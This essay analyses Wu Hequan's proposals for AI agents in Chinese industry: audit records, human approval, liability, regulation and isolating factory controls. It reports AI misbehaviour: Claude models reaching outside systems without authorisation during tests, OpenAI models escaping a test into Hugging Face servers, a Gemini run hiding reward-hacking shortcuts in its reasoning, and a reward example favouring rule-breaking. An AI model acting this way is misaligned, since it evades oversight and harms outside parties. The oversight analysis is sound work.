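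Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This fits Wu's approach of giving agents less access where the risk is higher. But an agent without web access cannot do much of the work that people want from it, and neither can an invoice agent that cannot reach the bank.

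### Can the record be trusted?

Wu wants the record to include an agent's decision-making, but evidence from Google suggests that this is the least reliable part of the record. In training, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

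Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. If those signs are a fair measure, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

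This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. The result does not mean that written reasoning is worthless, and developers can avoid this problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But the factory cannot see how its agent was trained, so it should give more weight to records that the agent does not write. If the agent's reasoning states that the invoice matches the order, but the order system shows that the agent never opened the order, the clerk should believe the order system.

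A complete record also helps only if somebody searches it properly. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems four times during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts by machine and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One person spending a minute on each of those 9.2 million would need about 77 years of full-time work.

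If the factory discovered in August that it had paid a fraudster in January, it might find the cause in the record, but the money would probably be gone. That is a good argument for the audit during operation that Wu added in November. Full records also conflict with his concern for privacy, because a log of everything the agent reads would contain the sick notes and bank details he wants to protect. He did not say how long companies should keep such logs or who should be able to read them.

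### Approval when requests are many

Wu suggested that agents can propose plans while users make the final decisions. This works well for one invoice, but companies may soon have more agents than staff. Zhou Zhifeng, a senior vice president of Ant, told the Shanghai forum about a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. If each agent asked for approval ten times a day, each employee would get about 33 requests a day. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, an employee would see one about every 30 working days. After weeks of approving harmless plans, many people would stop reading them carefully.

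Combining human approval with Wu's graded permissions would help by reducing the number of requests people have to review. If only one request in 50 needed human approval, each employee would get about two every three days and could consider them carefully. In Cui's article, a Siemens cybersecurity executive similarly said that the degree of human supervision should depend on the risk of the task.

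The clerk also has to see the right facts. A request to "pay the packaging supplier 48,000 yuan" looks harmless, but most clerks would call to check if they saw that the account number was new and that the company had paid the old one for six years. The bank should then carry out only the payment the clerk approved, so the agent cannot change the account or the amount afterwards.

### Who is liable?

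Wu said that a record would help identify "those who should be held accountable", but he did not say who that should be. Even if a log showed that the agent had relied on a forged invoice, it would not settle whether the factory, the agent's developer or the bank should bear the loss.

Others have gone a little further. Li Xinling reported that Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said an agent cannot bear legal liability, so the people, organisations and platforms behind it must. Chen Liang, a law school dean, proposed at the Shanghai forum that liability should follow control and fall on those who control an agent's goals, risk limits and training, who can prevent the harm, or who profit from the agent's actions. Even this does not settle the invoice case, because the factory set the payment limit and benefits from the agent, the developer trained the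 model, and the bank may have been best placed to notice that the account name was wrong.

The law could at least set a default. At the June security conference, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, called for clear boundaries of responsibility between the developers, deployers and operators of agents, according to 赖 and 黄. A reasonable default would require the company that deploys an agent to compensate the victim first, then let it recover money from a developer or bank whose fault contributed to the loss. The supplier would get its 48,000 yuan without having to find out which piece of software had failed.

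Wu's approval rule makes such a default more important, because if the clerk clicked "approve", the developer and the factory could both blame the clerk, even if the screen had hidden the change of account. In his reported remarks, Wu does not say whether a person who approves an agent's plan is also liable for it.

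## How does he weigh the growth of AI against its risks?

Wu wants Chinese industry to adopt AI agents, but he would keep them apart from the systems that control dangerous machines and give the agents more autonomy only gradually. This is close to the official Chinese aim of pursuing development and security together. He explained his position most fully in a June 2026 speech about factories. He is not known to have commented publicly on the larger worry that people could lose control of AI.

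### The official aim and the 2023 measures

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the official aim covers hackers and harmful content as well as AI that escapes its limits. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping called for innovation-driven development and greater awareness of risk. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, Zhong (钟, 2026) argued that countries must not refuse to develop or use AI because of its risks, and should instead speed up governance while they develop it.

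China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, put this aim into practice. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and act against illegal content. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities.

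According to China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023), Luo Fengying, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, said the measures were meant to promote generative AI and covered only services open to the public, not research and development by companies, universities and institutes. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is false or illegal content, because a model in a laboratory reaches almost nobody, unlike a public chatbot, which can spread a false rumour to millions of people. Filing paperwork before every experiment would also slow research down.

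That reasoning is weaker for agents, which can do harm without having any public users. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a closed cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test was research, but the break-in damaged an outside company. A factory that lets an agent run its machines also offers no service to the public, so the 2023 measures would not normally apply to it.

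### Later rules

The binding rules that followed are mostly about particular products and harms:

- **Labels:** Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Sun (孙, 2026), in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”*, reports that Beijing enforces both. In a 2026 campaign against the abuse of AI, the city also acted against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps.
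- **Cybersecurity Law:** An amendment in force since January 2026 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, and to stronger monitoring of risks.
- **Humanlike services:** Interim measures on AI that imitates human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026, according to 网信中国's *《网络安全标识管理办法》《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》7月起施行！* (2026).
- **Devices with agents:** On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry tightened network-access rules for phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) lists risk assessments and expert review of online updates among the requirements. App developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

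Local governments promote AI and regulate it at the same time. Sun's article covers ten measures Beijing wants to use to speed up the adoption of AI agents. They include a plan to explore graded supervision. A city official also offered up to 30 million yuan for qualifying projects.

Wu and Luo spoke at the same 2023 conference, but Wu's theme was security services. The main press accounts of Wu's speeches in 2023 and 2026 include no comment on the interim measures or the later rules, and Luo's defence of the measures is not evidence of Wu's opinion.

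### The speech on the industrial internet

On 30 June 2026 Wu told the Industrial Internet Conference that industry had formally entered a stage led by AI agents. Cheng Zijiao (程, 2026) reports in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2026年产业正式迈入智能体工业互联网新阶段* that Wu expected agents to coordinate machines across production lines and make production systems "self-learning, self-adapting and self-evolving". He also expected companies to rent the agents as a service.

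Wu presented this as the fourth stage in a history that began in the 1970s with closed control networks. Factories moved to industrial Ethernet from 2006 and to cloud platforms and 5G from 2016, but people still had to coordinate the whole system. ITBear's *邬贺铨：智能体融入工业互联网，发展脉络、机遇挑战与应对全解析* (2026) reports that Wu said the agent stage was only beginning, a qualification missing from Cheng's shorter report.

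Figures from later in the year support the qualification. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. But it also cites a KPMG survey in which 88 percent of companies had built agents into their systems and only 24 percent were earning a return on the investment.

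The first of three obstacles Wu named is weak computing power at the machine. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the small computer that runs a machine, can repeat a short program for years but has little capacity for an AI model.

The second is that suppliers' agents lack a common standard. If one company's agent reports that a press is "ready" when the power is on, and another's only when the guard is closed, a third agent that plans the work could make a dangerous mistake. China had published seven national standards on connecting agents by November, according to Xinhua. They should help, but suppliers still have to build products that follow them.

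The third and hardest obstacle is the conflict between predictable control and AI's random inference. According to ITBear, Wu said there was no effective answer to it yet.

### Why a press cannot wait for a model

Suppose a metal press has a light beam 30 centimetres in front of it. If a worker's hand breaks the beam at 2 metres a second, the press must stop within 150 milliseconds. The brake takes 100 milliseconds, which leaves 50 for the controller.

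A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a fixed cycle. In the worst case, a signal arrives just after a reading and has to wait for the next one. With a 10-millisecond cycle, the command still goes out within about 20 milliseconds.

Suppose that an AI model usually answers in 30 milliseconds but takes 200 once in 10,000 times. Its average is well within the limit. But if workers break the beam 20 times a day, 250 days a year, one press will stop late about once every two years, and a company with 100 presses will have about 50 late stops a year. Each time, the hand could travel 60 centimetres before the press stopped, twice the distance available.

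The model's answer can vary as well as its speed. Large models usually choose each piece of their output at random from several likely candidates. Engineers can make a model always pick the most likely one, but then it may give the same wrong answer every time. They also can't test a large model on every combination of camera images and text it might take in, whereas they can test a short stopping program on every relevant combination of signals.

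Others in the industry describe the same conflict. In *从“连得上”到“会思考”2026中国5G+工业互联网大会观察*, Zhang Rui (张, 2026) quotes Ma Pu of the control-system supplier Kyland (东土科技) calling it the central problem of industrial AI, though Ma has products to sell as the solution. According to Cui Shuang (崔, 2026) in *新型工业互联网，新在哪儿？*, a Huawei vice president said at the same November conference that robots cooperating precisely in the company's laboratory work need a steady network delay of about 10 milliseconds.

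### Isolated controls and gradual deployment

Wu proposes separating the part of the factory where agents work from the part that controls the machines. He also calls for limits on agents' permissions, local controls that keep working on their own, joint management by people and AI, and a cut-off for when an agent goes wrong. In his view, people must be able to step in to keep production safe, and companies should introduce cooperation between autonomous agents gradually.

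In the press shop, this could mean the following division of work:

| Decision | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders to run next week | Hours | The agent, within limits set by the manager |
| How fast the press should run | Minutes | The agent proposes a speed, and the controller rejects anything outside a safe range |
| Whether to stop for a hand | 50 milliseconds | The controller alone |

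Companies' reported successes mostly belong near the top of this table. At a ZTE site in Nanjing, an agent moves parts for the next day's orders closer to hand overnight. A wrong prediction means that a part has further to travel, but it doesn't injure anyone. ZTE told Xinhua that the agent had cut the distance covered in picking parts from more than 400 kilometres a month to 160.

Isolation is sound engineering and fairly conventional. A July commentary in the newspaper 人民邮电报, *深化人工智能与工业互联网融合应用 一体推进新型工业化* (2026), also recommended separate networks for controls and AI, with cut-offs to keep one failed module from stopping a whole line. But an agent can do harm without touching the controls. If it postpones maintenance to meet a delivery date, the brake may wear until it takes 140 milliseconds to stop the press instead of 100. The controller still reacts within 20 milliseconds, but the total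 stopping time is now 160, which is too long. The controller should measure the braking time itself and keep the press from running when that time gets too long.

Another of Wu's proposals conflicts with isolation. AI clashes with the predictable control and closed design of PLCs, so he suggested moving PLC functions to the cloud, which makes control depend on a network. This can work for ordinary production. Huawei told the November conference that a steel-products plant in Huai'an runs more than 4,000 cloud-based PLCs over 5G, on the same network as its robots. But the stop that protects a worker's hand should stay in a local controller, because a broken connection must not delay it.

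Strict separation also limits what Wu promised at the start of his speech. A production system that keeps changing itself is no longer the one engineers tested, but restricting it to suggestions leaves it with little autonomy. Wu's gradual approach is a reasonable way to handle this, but the reports of the speech describe no test that an agent must pass before moving to the next step.

### Li Peigen's doubts about autonomy

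Li Peigen, another member of the Academy of Engineering, is more sceptical about how far agents have come. At a manufacturing forum in Guangzhou on 23 October 2026, he said that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses. Song Jie (宋, 2026) reports three reasons for his view in *工程院士李培根*. Agents based on language models adapt poorly to a company's particular circumstances. Models that reason well about moderately complex problems can still fail systematically on harder ones. And some suppliers sell old automation software as agents, so buyers can't easily tell what they are getting.

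Li does not oppose the technology. He described a carmaker whose AI system had raised the accuracy of supply-chain forecasts from 72 to 89 percent. He concluded that in high-risk work, companies need a finer division of labour between people and machines, and must know where a person has to stay responsible.

Li and Wu would probably give a factory similar advice, even though one announces a new stage and the other warns about hype. ITBear's *下一个十年工业互联网蓝图* (2026) reports that Wu wants factories to try out changes on a "digital twin", a detailed computer simulation of the plant. Li's remarks weaken that suggestion, because he pointed out that friction and the springiness of sheet metal differ between simulation and factory. A twin that gets friction wrong could show a press stopping in time when the real one would not, so a change that works in the simulation should then be tried on the real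 machine with nobody near it.

### Fang Binxing's four limits

Fang Binxing, an academician at Guangzhou University, is concerned with agents that change their own goals or powers. At a conference on large models on 20 November 2026 he proposed four limits, which Song Yajuan (宋, 2026) sets out in *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险*:

- An agent may make plans, but may not rewrite its final goal.
- It may improve itself, but may not approve its own improvements.
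- It may use resources, but may not keep acquiring more by itself.
- It may use tools, but may not widen its own permissions.

Fang said there was no evidence that AI is conscious, but that it could still be dangerous. If an agent's goal outweighs its constraints, it will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles. For example, suppose an agent in training gets 10 points for finishing a task and loses 15 for breaking a rule, but the system detects only half of the violations. When breaking the rule is the only way to finish, doing so earns an average of 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points, while giving up earns nothing. Training then favours breaking the rule, even if the agent has no malice or awareness.

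He blamed reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and said that older training methods keep a model to a correct process. That contrast is too simple, because older methods also score a model's output and do not guarantee that it follows rules. Developers using reinforcement learning can also reward good conduct along the way. But he is right that rewarding only the result encourages shortcuts.

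Fang's last limit overlaps with Wu's graded permissions and stepwise authority. His second fills a gap in the June speech, because someone has to decide which changes a "self-evolving" factory accepts, and under Fang's rule that could not be the agent. The two approaches also depend on each other, since a rule against widening permissions is of little use unless something outside the agent enforces it. The Hugging Face break-in shows how good that enforcement has to be, because the models were not supposed to have internet access but got it by exploiting a security flaw in the barrier.

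### Andrew Yao and loss of control

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, belongs to the other national academy, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2025 he said that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work, was arriving faster than expected. Jin (2025) reports in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* that Yao cited several experts who argue that such AI may become smarter than people and hard to control. Yao himself was concerned that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Nobody can yet prove that a large model will always act as its makers intend, the way a mathematician can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order.

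Wu's third obstacle is a small version of the same problem. Engineers running a factory press can get round it by surrounding the unpredictable AI with a simple controller whose behaviour they can check, because they know what the press must never do. This would be much harder with an AI that can write software, move money and persuade people. Nobody could list all its dangerous actions in advance, and it might find ways round the controller that the designers had missed.

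Yao therefore looks beyond the individual machine. He helped found the series of scientific meetings that produced the April 2026 London statement on AI-driven attacks. Its signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release, and to delay the release if necessary. They also want legal commitments, because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. In the full text, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, they give the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, and include loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI among the risks ahead. They do not call for AI development to stop, since the delays they propose apply to particular models and need not be permanent.

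A general pause has prominent critics in China. Zheng (郑, 2026) argues in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* that breaches in particular tests do not prove a general loss of control or justify halting all related research and applications. Zheng still takes the breaches seriously, and praises the new version of China's AI safety governance framework for listing models that deceive evaluators or escape isolation as risks. The article also discusses American proposals for the American and Chinese governments to set up a hotline and notify each other of serious AI incidents.

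Wu's reported remarks do not address a pause or an international agreement on AI. His 2024 appeal for the world to share in governing the internet was about a different subject and named no specific measures. His support for agents in industry suggests that he would oppose a general halt, but it does not show whether he would accept a delay for one dangerous model. Neither does the cut-off he wants in factories, because it applies to agents already at work, while the London proposal is about unreleased models.
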